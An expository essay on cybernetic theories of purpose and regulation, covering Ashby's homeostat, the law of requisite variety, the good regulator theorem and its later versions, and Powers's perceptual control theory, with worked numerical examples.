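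Ashby used the same argument against McDougall, who had contrasted a billiard ball with a guinea pig. The ball stays where someone puts it, but a guinea pig on a lawn runs back to its hole, turns back if someone pushes it away, and finds a way past anything in its path. McDougall offered this as typical of living things. Ashby replied that McDougall could hardly have chosen a clearer example of stability.

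Ashby later made the much broader claim that every machine, "as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web). In the second edition of *Design for a Brain*, he wrote that all isolated state-determined systems go towards equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi, in his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all the states open to them and never settle. The claim is more plausible for systems that lose energy through friction. But by this standard, even a cup of tea cooling to room temperature performs selection, so selection is too common to tell us which things have purposes.

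### Why no part contains the goal

Ashby pointed out that someone who first uses a compound microscope has to learn to push the slide the wrong way. If the object appears to the right of centre, pushing the slide further to the right brings it back. In a simple model, *e*(*t*) is how far to the right of centre the object appears after *t* pushes. For each unit of *e*, the student pushes the slide *a* units to the right, and for each unit of push, the object appears to move *b* units to the right. Then

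*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) + *ab* *e*(*t*) = (1 + *ab*) *e*(*t*)

If we ignore the magnification, *b* is 1 with the naked eye and −1 with the microscope. The table shows where the object appears if it starts 8 units to the right.

| Student's habit | Naked eye (*b* = 1) | Microscope (*b* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes towards the centre (*a* = −0.5) | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 12, 18, 27 |
| Pushes away from the centre (*a* = 0.5) | 8, 12, 18, 27 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |

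The object approaches the centre only when *a* and *b* have opposite signs, so neither habit is right or wrong by itself. An anatomist who knew everything about the student's nerves could not tell where the movements would lead without knowing about the microscope. Ashby made the same point about an engine driver who crosses to the other side of his cab, where bending the elbow opens the throttle instead of closing it. In general, two stable systems may form an unstable whole when connected, and two unstable systems may form a stable one.

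A reference value, such as the setting on a thermostat's dial, is a goal only if the rest of the loop makes it one. Suppose an electrician reverses the connection, so that the heater comes on when the room is above 20 °C and goes off when it is below. A room at 21 °C will now get hotter, and in winter a room at 19 °C will get colder. The dial still points to 20 °C, but the room moves away from that temperature. The dial still matters in a working thermostat, because turning it changes the temperature that the room stays near.

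### Whose purpose?

Ashby treated the organism and its environment as a single state-determined system because the environment helps determine where behaviour leads. He defined the environment as the variables that affect the organism and those that its behaviour changes. The fire warms the cat, the cat moves, and the movement changes how much the fire warms it. The stability is a property of the cat and the fire together, so strictly speaking the goal-seeking is too.

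Ashby also thought that the line between organism and environment was partly arbitrary. One can treat a sculptor's chisel, or the bones of his arm, either as part of what shapes the marble or as part of what his nervous system has to control. Similarly, when a child learns to chew bread without biting its tongue, Ashby argued, the tongue is as much a part of the cerebral cortex's environment as the bread is.

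We can use the essential variables to identify who a purpose belongs to. In another of Ashby's examples, a bird chases a butterfly, and each animal's movements change what the other sees and does. The two animals and the air form one system with one field. Some lines in this field end with the bird fed, and others with the butterfly escaping. We can say that the bird's purpose is to catch the butterfly and the butterfly's is to escape, because different regions of the field keep each of them alive. This approach also gives a sensible answer for a stove, which has no essential variables but keeps its owner's temperature within limits, so the purpose is the owner's.

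The torpedo fits Ashby's account badly. It is goal-seeking in his sense, since it turns back towards the ship whenever something pushes it off course, but it is hardly adaptive, because it destroys itself when it succeeds. To call sinking the ship its purpose, an observer has to choose that region of the field, and the torpedo's survival doesn't justify the choice. Ashby's account therefore gives an observer less freedom in assigning purposes to animals than the 1943 definition did, but about as much with machines.

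### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator with few responses can achieve. "Variety" here means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose the weather can add between 1 and 8 units of heat to a body, which can shed either 0 or 4 units. The table shows how many units above normal the body's temperature ends up.

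| Heat load | Body sheds 0 | Body sheds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |

The law assumes that different disturbances have different outcomes under any one response, so no column may contain the same number twice. If the body always responds in the same way, the eight heat loads lead to eight different temperatures. If it uses both responses, one of them must handle at least four of the heat loads, which lead to at least four different temperatures. So at least four outcomes remain, whatever rule the body follows. It can achieve exactly four by shedding nothing for loads of 1 to 4 and 4 units for loads of 5 to 8, which leaves it 1, 2, 3 or 4 units too warm.

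The same argument works for any numbers:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The eight heat loads have 3 bits of variety and the two responses have 1, so at least 2 bits must remain in the body's temperature. The body would need eight responses to stay at exactly its normal temperature under all eight loads.

We can use the law to identify purposes that a system cannot achieve. If the body can survive at only three of the possible temperatures, it cannot survive all eight heat loads with two responses, however clever its brain is. But a body with enough responses may still use them badly. If it shed 4 units under light loads and nothing under heavy ones, it would end up with eight different temperatures, as many as if it had never responded.

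The law also doesn't help to choose a purpose, since it concerns only the number of outcomes and doesn't rank them. Four fatal temperatures satisfy it as well as four comfortable ones. If an animal has a thick shell that makes heat loads of 1 and 2 lead to the same temperature, the assumption about the columns fails, and the animal may need fewer responses than the formula gives.

Ashby's law sets a minimum for the regulator's variety but no maximum. A body with twenty possible responses can ignore twelve of them. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, state the law more loosely, as requiring similar amounts of variety in the regulator and the system, and warn that a regulator with far more states than the system will do badly. That warning may be good advice for designers, but it isn't part of Ashby's law.

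### The good regulator theorem

The law concerns how many responses a regulator has. Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later asked how those responses must relate to the thing being regulated. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed to prove that regulation requires making a model, which earlier writers had treated as one possible method. Conant and Ashby thought the result could be the basis for a theoretical neurology, because physiologists could learn from it what a brain must do.

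Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance, and they called control by error primitive and inferior. In a cow, for example, control by error works through a centre in the brain that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby concluded that the feedback loop ordinarily serves only as a reserve. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined teleological behaviour by this loop, so under their definition the regulators that Conant and Ashby considered best are the least teleological.

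The theorem itself has three ingredients. *S* is the state of the system, which occurs with known probabilities. *R* is the regulator's response, which may be partly random, and *Z* is the outcome that *S* and *R* together determine. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log2 *p*(*z*)

which is 0 if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more evenly spread. An optimal regulator makes *H*(*Z*) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response by a fixed rule *R* = *h*(*S*), with exactly one response for each state of the system.

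The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator never chooses at random between two outcomes. Suppose cool, mild and hot weather are equally likely, and a body keeps its normal temperature in cool and hot weather. On mild days it is equally likely to do nothing, which keeps its temperature normal, or to save heat, which makes it 1 unit too warm. Its temperature is normal with probability 5/6 and too high with probability 1/6, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. Doing nothing on every mild day reduces the entropy to 0.

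The general argument is the same. If a regulator uses two responses to the same state and they lead to different outcomes, moving some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but it would do equally well by always using one of them, which gives the fixed rule *h*.

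This is much less than the title promises. Conant and Ashby conceded that their proof allows optimal regulators that are not models, though these are unnecessarily complex. They also surveyed several meanings of "model" and found "as many definitions possible to isomorphism as to model". They settled on a definition in which the regulator's response is a function of the system's state. In their abstract they promised an isomorphism, in which each state of the system would have its own counterpart in the regulator. But the body that sheds 0 or 4 units does as well as two responses allow, and it responds to eight heat loads in only two ways, so if it is a model of the weather, it distinguishes only light loads from heavy ones.

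Bad regulators can also follow fixed rules. The body that sheds heat under light loads and retains it under heavy ones has exactly one response to each state of the weather. If a shell keeps the weather out completely, the simplest optimal rule is to do the same thing every day. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the animal inside is then a model of the weather, even though nobody could learn about the weather by watching it.

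A constant temperature scores well on entropy, as it does on Wallenmaier's measure, even if it is fatal. Alicea and colleagues want to define intelligence as good regulation without purpose. Conant and Ashby's mathematics suits that aim because it includes no goal beyond keeping the outcome the same.

### Later versions of the theorem

The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the exact state of the system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that an agent with limited senses and a memory does not meet. In "Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem" (2021), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, gave the regulator only an observation *X*, which may reveal the state *S* imperfectly. The best response then depends on *X* only through the probabilities *P*(*S* | *X*), because two observations that give the same probabilities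 have the same best response.

A regulator with a single task need not store those probabilities. Suppose a woman hears a forecast in the morning and writes herself a note saying whether to take an umbrella that evening. She would take one if the chance of rain were 60 per cent or 90 per cent, so the note need only read "umbrella". Now suppose she won't know until the evening whether she has to decide about the umbrella or about cancelling a garden party, which she would do only if the chance of rain were above 80 per cent. The note then has to distinguish 60 per cent from 90. If enough different decisions are possible, it has to record the probability itself.

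Wentworth's version works the same way. The regulator stores something about *X* in a memory *M*, and a second input *Y* later determines which task it has. If every difference in the probabilities matters for some possible task, the simplest memory that permits the best response to every task corresponds exactly to *P*(*S* | *X*). This is a model in a much fuller sense than a fixed rule. But the result requires a regulator that responds optimally to a wide range of tasks, and an animal with only a few needs can do well without one.

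In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to agents that sense only part of their surroundings and respond over time. According to the summary in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, they showed that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. The beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and need not correspond to anything stored inside the agent.

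Such beliefs may be very simple. An observer could say that the animal in the insulating shell believes no weather will harm it, a belief that is true and that the animal never has to update. Virgo and colleagues therefore cover many agents that Wentworth's theorem leaves out, but a biologist who dissected one of these agents might find no part that stored the attributed belief.

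## Ultrastability and the homeostat

Ashby used the term ultrastability for a mechanism that could improve a system's behaviour without containing any information about which change was right. An ultrastable system changes its own wiring at random whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, and stops making changes when it is stable again. Ashby wanted the mechanism to account for adaptations such as a kitten finding out how close to sit to a fire, or a student learning to reverse the way he pushes the slide when he starts using a compound microscope.

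### A random search with a test

The system has a fast loop and a slow one, which work together as follows:

1. In the fast loop, the animal acts on its surroundings and they act back on it, in a way that depends on its present wiring.
2. The slow loop watches the essential variables and does nothing while they stay within their limits.
3. If one of them crosses a limit, the slow loop changes the wiring at random.
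4. The animal carries on with the new wiring for a while. If the variable is still outside its limits, the slow loop changes the wiring again.
5. If the variable has come back, the wiring stays as it is.

Each wiring gives the animal and its surroundings a different field, and the search continues until it reaches one that keeps the essential variables within their limits.

Under the microscope, each push multiplies the object's distance from the centre by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the student's habit. With his old habit of −0.5, the object moves from 8 units to 12, 18 and 27. Suppose he picks a new habit at random whenever the distance is more than 20. If he picks −1/3, the next push moves the object to 36. If he then picks 0.5, it moves to 18, 9 and 4.5, and he keeps this habit without learning that microscopes reverse the image.

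If a trial is too short, it can lead to the rejection of a habit that works. If the student had picked 0.2 instead of 0.5, the object would have moved from 36 to 28.8, 23.0 and 18.4, but he would have dropped the habit if he had judged it after one push. Ashby pointed out that long trials are risky too, because a bad wiring has more time to do damage. The limits that trigger a change must also be narrower than the lethal limits, or the animal will die before the search begins.

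Ashby claimed that animals that learn by trial and error must be ultrastable. He imagined a drug that slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Something must have changed overnight, yet stayed constant during each series of tests. He called a variable that behaves like this a step-function. The argument shows that such variables exist, but not that they change at random or in response to danger. He took those features from his definition of trial and error, in which an animal makes trials only when something is wrong and no trial builds on the one before. He also admitted that there was almost no direct physiological evidence for step-functions.

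### The machine

Ashby built the homeostat to test this reasoning. Steve Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015), dates its completion to March 1948, a little later than Asaro does. The machine had four identical units, each topped by a pivoted magnet carrying a wire. The wire dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so its voltage depended on the magnet's position. A valve turned this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current flowed to coils in the other three units and pushed on their magnets, and their currents pushed on its magnet in the same way. Each unit could also act on itself.

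On its way to a coil, each current passed through a switch that set its direction and a control that set how much of it got through. For a single unit acting on itself, the equation that Battle gives becomes

acceleration = *hax* − *jv*

where *x* is the magnet's distance from the centre, *v* is its velocity, *h* is the strength of the coil and *j* is the drag. The connection *a* can be positive or negative. If it is negative, the magnet returns to the centre after a push, and if it is positive, the magnet runs away to one side. With four units, the forces from all four connections add up.

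In the slow loop, each unit had a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions. Ashby took the connection strengths for these positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed, and the unit's uniselector moved one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The four uniselectors had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, as Ashby wrote, though some of the values were duplicates.

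The search was random only in the sense that the order of the settings had nothing to do with the problem. Ashby had fixed the settings when he built the machine, so the positions of the magnets and uniselectors together determined what happened next. Someone who watched only the magnets would think the machine changed its behaviour spontaneously. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), attributes the homeostat's new behaviour purely to this randomisation, not to any innate tendency to change.

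### Reversed connections and tied magnets

In the simplest demonstration, one unit acted on itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection. The magnet ran past its limit, the uniselector moved one step, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth succeeded.

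Ashby connected two units of the homeostat. He set the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and let a uniselector set the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When he reversed the first effect, the pair became unstable, and the uniselector's next setting made it stable again by reversing the second. A student learning to use a microscope has to make the same kind of reversal, because the image moves in the opposite direction to the slide.

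Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected backwards. An ordinary automatic pilot connected this way would increase every roll until the plane crashed. An ultrastable one would also increase the roll at first, but would switch to a new setting once the roll became large enough. Ashby wrote that such a pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random", but this would be safe only if the plane were high enough to survive any settings that failed.

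In another test, Ashby tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. He says nobody had thought of this complication until the machine was finished. The fibre made a stable group of three units unstable, and the uniselectors moved until they reached a new stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, so the new setting had depended on the fibre. This is good evidence that Ashby had not built the solution in, since no part of the homeostat was designed to deal with a fibre. But he published typical tracings rather than success rates, so we can't tell from them how often the machine recovered or how long it usually took.

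Ashby thought that animals recover from surgery in a similar way. Marina, an early experimenter, had cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached them in each other's place. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together. Ashby argued that crossed muscles are just another change in the environment for the cerebral cortex. To explain the recovery, he had to assume that losing binocular vision excites the brain enough to trigger rewiring. This assumption adds a new limit to those that trigger rewiring in the theory, because a monkey with badly aligned eyes can still have normal blood pressure and blood glucose.

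### Training by punishment

Ashby also trained the homeostat. He connected three units and made a rule that whenever he moved magnet 1, magnet 2 should move the opposite way. If it did not, he would punish the machine by pushing magnet 3 to an extreme position, which would make the uniselectors move. Magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1 on the first two tests, and he punished the machine both times. On the next three tests, it moved the opposite way.

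The homeostat now followed the rule, although none of its parts contained the rule or detected whether magnet 2 had moved correctly. Ashby counted the trainer as part of the system because the trainer's actions completed the loop. A human trainer isn't necessary. In one experiment Ashby described, a sheet of glass separated a pike from some minnows, and the pike hit its nose whenever it attacked them. Ashby treated reward as the removal of something unpleasant, but conceded that mammals have special mechanisms his theory did not explain. Thirsty dogs, for instance, stop drinking after about the right amount even when a surgical opening prevents the water from reaching their stomachs.

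### Forgetting and the time problem

The homeostat kept nothing from earlier searches. If it adapted to one environment, then to another, and then returned to the first, it had to search again and was no quicker than before. Ashby contrasted this with a child, who can learn what two times three is without forgetting two times two.

The machine could sometimes find one setting that suited two environments. Ashby reversed a connection from time to time, and the second setting the uniselector tried was stable both ways, so the machine kept it. But finding such a setting becomes very unlikely as the number of environments grows. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average. Finding a single setting for *N* environments then takes an average of 10ᴺ/10 seconds, which is 100 seconds for three environments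 and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

The same problem arises with many variables. Ashby considered a system with *N* variables, each with a probability *p* of becoming stable in any second, and compared three ways the whole system could become stable. The table gives the time for each way when *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 1/2.

| How the variables become stable | Ashby's formula | Average time |
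|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*ᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | *N*/*p* | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
| All at once but independently | About 1/*p* | About 2 seconds |

Ashby printed "8 minutes" and "½ sec" for the last two rows, but these do not follow from his formulas. The 2 seconds in the last row is the average for a single variable. The slowest of the thousand takes about 11 seconds to become stable, because roughly half of those still unstable become stable each second. These corrections don't affect Ashby's conclusion that a brain cannot wait for one setting that solves all its problems together.

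### Partly separate systems

Ashby's solution was to divide the system into parts that can search separately. He cited an experiment in which a sea anemone was given pieces of meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, that side accepted only the meat. The other side still accepted both until it had gone through the same trials. A set of separate ultrastable systems can improve gradually, and one part can learn something new without destroying what another has learned.

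Completely separate parts cannot handle tasks that depend on one another, though. A learner driver who can barely keep a car on the road may swerve when he changes gear. He needs to stop the gear change from disturbing his steering, but he still has to coordinate the two when he turns a corner. Ashby therefore proposed a system, which he called multistable, whose parts are connected only some of the time. Two parts cannot affect each other while the variables between them stay constant.

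Ashby tried to build a multistable system, the Dispersive and Multistable System (DAMS). The index to his journal shows that he soon ran into trouble. In 1951 he noted that DAMS was too small to show multistability. Another entry, on how to arrange its essential variables, environment and network, has a later cross-reference with the remark that there is no general solution. Ashby had demonstrated ultrastability with the homeostat, but DAMS gave him no comparable demonstration of multistability. His calculation shows how much time separate searches can save, but it assumes that the problem can be divided up, which is often the hard part.

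*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) applies Ashby's two loops to the problem of forgetting. The fast loop recalls and updates patterns within an existing memory. The slow loop adds or merges parts of the memory, changing its structure only as much as necessary, whereas the homeostat's uniselector replaced the old setting.

Ashby defended some of the homeostat's failures on the grounds that animals fail in the same ways. The machine could not avoid a danger that came without warning, and neither can an animal that swallows a tasteless poison. It also failed if its limits were in the wrong place. Ashby compared this with a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain, whose mother had several times found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. He wanted to copy the brain, not improve on it, so he counted shared failures in the homeostat's favour. But any method that learns from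 warnings will fail without them, so these cases are only weak evidence that the brain works like a homeostat.

### Objections at the Macy conference

Ashby presented the homeostat to the American cyberneticians at the ninth Macy conference in March 1952. Bigelow, who had helped to write the 1943 paper, said that it "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". The zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that invertebrates search by random trying, as the homeostat does. Ashby replied that biologists had often described animals, from single-celled ones upwards, trying things at random in difficult situations. When another participant suggested that this was surely not the only way an organism could find a favourable condition, Ashby said that he knew of no other.

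This was too strong, since an animal can also search systematically or use what it already knows. Ashby wrote in his journal that Bigelow had strongly insisted that random search had no advantage over systematic search. A few pages later he argued that when the number of possibilities is huge, a supposedly systematic search is effectively random for the small portion it covers. This answer is reasonable if nothing is known about where the solutions are. But if similar settings tend to give similar results, a search that starts from the best setting so far will usually do better than one that ignores it.

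Bigelow also asked why finding a solution should count as learning. He said that if someone keeps banging a box with a hole in the bottom, a ball bearing inside will eventually fall out, and on Ashby's view it would have learned. The logician Walter Pitts answered that the homeostat was a bit better than that. He was right, because the homeostat can search again each time someone reverses a connection, whereas the ball stays out once it has fallen.

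Ashby answered that an animal behaves differently after it has learned something, and so does the homeostat. He gave a better answer in his book, where he noted that a car also behaves differently after an accident, which is why most psychologists speak of learning only when the later behaviour is better adapted. The homeostat meets this stricter criterion, since its new setting is stable where the old one was not. By the end of the discussion, Bigelow had accepted that Claude Shannon's maze-solving mechanical mouse was a learning device, and McCulloch replied that the homeostat was one in the same sense.

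### Mobile homeostats

Ashby imagined a homeostat that could move around and look for light. Its limits would apply to the brightness it sensed, so it would keep changing its wiring until its movements kept it in bright places. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle (2014) simulated such a robot using the original homeostat design. The robot took longer to reach equilibrium when he added units and less time when he removed connections between them. Both results agree with Ashby's argument about large, fully connected systems.

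Battle then built a physical robot with two units, one for each motor. The units were not directly connected to each other. Four light sensors detected the apparent brightness and direction of a single lamp. The robot checked its limits every three seconds and switched to new random connections if the light was too weak or a motor was stuck at its maximum. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted for 20 trials (one minute).

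The robot found many stable settings, but in many of them it only spun on the spot, and Battle called these solutions degenerate. He was more interested in one where the robot circled the lamp backwards about every 6.7 seconds. This shows that Ashby's idea can work in a real machine, though Battle analysed only one such orbit. The robot also had help from two separate routines. One returned it to a fixed distance from the lamp if it strayed too far, after which the search continued, and the other made it reverse after a collision.

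The spinning robots stayed within their limits, which required only enough light and motors that were not stuck. Battle wanted a robot that sought the light, but the slow loop did not test for that. A random search finds whatever satisfies its test, so the builder may get something he did not intend.

### Goal-seeking without a represented goal

The homeostat seems to seek a goal without containing a description of it. A thermostat responds to the size and direction of its error, whereas the homeostat's slow loop only detects that a magnet has gone too far. Because the loop doesn't need information about which connection is at fault or how to correct it, the homeostat can recover from a reversal that would make an ordinary thermostat fail, though it spends time on wrong settings.

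The limits are still in the machine, however. An engineer could find the relay that closes at 45 degrees and work out which magnet positions the homeostat avoids. She could not tell from the relay alone what the machine keeps steady in the outside world, because that also depends on its sensors. In an example of Ashby's, a machine has limits of 0 and 10, and its sensor turns an outside quantity *A* into the signal 5*A* − 20. The machine will keep changing until it holds *A* between 4 and 6. If someone changes the sensor to send 5*A* + 5, the same machine will hold *A* between −1 and 1. Similarly, a light-seeking machine with a red filter over its sensor will seek red places, and with a green filter it will seek green ones.

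So the builder chooses the goal by choosing the limits and the sensors, and the machine finds the means. But the builder also restricts the means by deciding which settings the machine can try, and it will search for ever if none of them works. Ashby had hoped to treat the homeostat as an amplifier that selects more than its designer had to specify. After estimating in his journal how much design had gone into it, he concluded in 1952 that its amplification factor was less than 1. This is plausible, because choosing one of the machine's 390,625 settings takes only 18.6 bits of information, or fewer than 19 yes-or-no decisions, and Ashby must have made far more than that when he designed it.

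Two recent papers treat the limits differently. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) describes them as the fixed criterion in Ashby's scheme, and contrasts this with controllers in which a higher level adjusts the desired values. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies ultrastability to AI agents, but says that the slow loop changes the limits when an agent repeatedly breaks them. Ashby kept the limits fixed, and his search depended on that. A homeostat that could widen its limits might stop searching while its magnets were still running away. Revising a target may be sensible for an AI agent whose first target was poor, but the agent then needs some other standard to judge whether the new target is better or just easier to meet.

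*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) defends Ashby against a common complaint about the 1943 paper, that it reduced purpose to outward behaviour and feedback. It argues that essential variables belong to the system itself, which reorganises to preserve its own norms. This is convincing for a fungus, which will die if it dries out whether or not anyone has set a limit on its water content. But the homeostat came to no harm when a magnet passed 45 degrees, and Ashby told the Macy conference that the choice of the central position as the best one was arbitrary. He thought natural selection fills the builder's role in animals, producing genes that specify the essential variables and the limits that trigger a change but leave the details of behaviour to the search.

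## Perceptual control theory's loop

What the homeostat keeps steady in the outside world depends on its sensors. William Powers, who trained as a physicist, built a theory of behaviour on a similar point. In perceptual control theory, organisms control what they perceive by varying their actions as much as necessary. Powers, Clark and McFarland published the first version in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (1960), and Powers developed it in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*.

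Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, introduces the theory with a contrast that the psychologist William James drew in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings for good, whereas Romeo finds another route if a wall blocks his way. Marken concludes that Rosenblueth and colleagues were wrong to think that heading for a goal is enough to make behaviour purposeful. This is a little unfair, since they reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour with feedback, but their definition of a goal did not mention getting around obstacles.

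### A car in a crosswind

The equations for the heated room, *o* = *K*(*r* − *p*) and *p* = *o* + *d*, gave the value at which the input settles. They also give the output:

*o* = *K*(*r* − *d*)/(1 + *K*)

As the gain *K* grows, *p* approaches *r* and *o* approaches *r* − *d*. At high gain, the perception therefore stays close to the reference value, and the output changes by almost as much as the disturbance, in the opposite direction.

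Suppose a woman is driving in a crosswind. She sees how far the car is to the right of the lane's centre (*p*) and tries to keep this distance at 0. The disturbance *d* is how far to the right the wind would push the car over the next stretch of road if she did nothing, and *o* is how far to the right her steering moves it over the same stretch. (A real car would go on drifting for as long as the wind blew, which the simple equations ignore.) With a gain of 49, the distances in centimetres are:

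| Wind | *d* | Steering, *o* | Position she sees, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the left | 100 | −98 | 2 |
| Light, from the left | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very strong, from the right | −150 | 147 | −3 |

The driver's steering varies over a range of 245 cm, and the car's position varies over a range of 5 cm. If she controlled her output, that is, held it near a chosen value, she would keep the wheel still, and a strong wind would push the car a metre out of place.

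She doesn't need to detect the wind, because she steers only by where she sees the car is. She would steer the same way against a sloping road or a soft tyre. A passenger couldn't predict her steering from the wind alone, because it also depends on where she wants the car to be. If she decides to keep 20 cm to the right of the centre, away from oncoming lorries, the strong wind from the left makes her steer by −78.4 instead of −98, and the car settles 21.6 cm to the right of the centre.

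### A flame beside the thermostat

An observer can usually describe the driver as controlling the car's position, because what she sees matches where the car is. Controlling a perception differs from controlling the thing perceived when something affects only the sensor, like the lamp that left a household cold. With a gain of 99 and the dial at 20 °C, the heated room settled at 19.7 °C on a night when it would otherwise have been at −10 °C. Suppose someone holds a small flame near the thermostat, which warms the sensor by 5 degrees and the room hardly at all. Without heating, the sensor would read −5 °C, so its reading settles at (1980 − 5)/100 = 19.75 °C. The heater now contributes only 24.75 degrees, and the room cools to 14.75 °C.

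The reading is even slightly closer to the set point than before. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, drew the practical lesson that a control system is useful to its owner only if its input depends solely on the effect the owner wants.

In the 1960 paper, Powers, Clark and McFarland argued that a loop acts only on its own signals and that nothing else exists for it. They extended this to the loops in people that deal with human relationships, which they thought had no access to what was happening outside. This is true of a single loop but misleading about a person. Someone who feels cold at home can look at a second thermometer or notice the flame. These are also perceptions, but perceptions from different senses seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time.

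A loop may also control a combination of things in the world rather than any single one. Marken repeats an example from Powers's book, the taste of lemonade, which combines the effects of sugar, acid, oils and water. To simplify, suppose that the taste is the amount of sugar minus the amount of acid, and that a cook keeps it at 3. If a friend squeezes in 2 more units of acid, the cook adds 2 units of sugar. An observer who measured the sugar and the acid separately would find that both had changed. The same idea suggests that if a mouse and a vole give the cat at the mousehole the same perception, the cat's goal does not distinguish between them.

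### The behavioural illusion

So far, one unit of output has always changed the perception by one unit. In a car with different steering, a degree of turn at the wheel might move the car by *g* centimetres, so that *p* = *go* + *d*. The output is then

*o* = *K*(*r* − *d*)/(1 + *gK*)

When *gK* is large, this is close to (*r* − *d*)/*g*, which depends on the car's *g* but not on the driver's gain. The table shows two drivers in two cars, with a wind of 100 and a reference value of 0.

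| Driver's gain, *K* | Car's steering, *g* | Turn of the wheel, *o* | Position, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | −98.0° | 2.0 cm |
| 100 | 1 | −99.0° | 1.0 cm |
| 50 | 2 | −49.5° | 1.0 cm |
| 100 | 2 | −49.8° | 0.5 cm |

Doubling the driver's gain changes the steering by 1 per cent or less, and doubling *g* halves it. A psychologist who plotted the steering against the wind would get a straight line with a slope of about −1/*g*, which describes the car. Powers called the mistake of thinking that the slope describes the driver the behavioural illusion.

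The effect of action on perception can also be nonlinear. If *g*(*o*) is the effect of an output *o*, then with a high gain *g*(*o*) is close to *r* − *d*, so *o* takes whatever value makes this true. Suppose the car moves by the cube of the wheel's angle. Winds of 8, 27 and 64 then require angles of about −2, −3 and −4. The psychologist would see responses grow more slowly as the wind gets stronger, and might conclude that drivers become less sensitive to strong winds. The same driver would produce a different curve in a car with a different steering linkage.

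Powers's own example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, so it turns its head to follow a passing bug. The usual explanation is that the bug's image moves across the retina and excites nerves, which make the neck muscles turn the head. But if the head follows the bug perfectly, the image stays still and no movement excites the nerves. Powers concluded that the explanation contradicts itself, which is too strong, because the head never follows the bug quite perfectly. In the crosswind example, an error of only 2 cm produces 98 cm of steering, and a similarly small movement of the image could turn the bird's head. Powers is more convincing when he says that the precise match between bug and head comes from the geometry, and that we can learn little from it about the bird's nerves.

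He also applied the argument to rats that get one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. A rat that keeps its food at 2 pellets a minute has to press 20 times a minute when *n* is 10 and 40 times when *n* is 20. If the experimenter adds a free pellet every minute, the rat with *n* = 10 needs to press only 10 times a minute. The rate of pressing thus depends heavily on the apparatus. The simplest version of reinforcement theory, in which food strengthens the behaviour that produced it, predicts that a rat will press less when it gets less food per press. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011) point out in *Perceptual Control Theory* that rats press more, at least while they can still get enough food.

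A simple loop cannot fully explain the rat's behaviour, though. Real rats eventually stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers any food, but a simple loop would go on pressing hard for ever because the error would never shrink.

The illusion holds only when the loop's gain is high and disturbances are slow enough for the loop to settle, as Powers assumed in his derivation. Fast or unpredictable disturbances reveal more about the organism, which is how Cao and colleagues measured longer feedback delays in patients with cerebellar damage.

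### Loops that set other loops

In the knee-jerk reflex, a loop through the spinal cord opposes any stretch of a muscle. Powers, Clark and McFarland proposed that the brain moves the leg by changing the reflex's reference value, which makes the reflex itself move the leg, so the brain doesn't have to switch the reflex off to keep it from opposing the movement. The output of a higher loop is therefore a goal for a lower one, and only the lowest loops act directly on the outside world.

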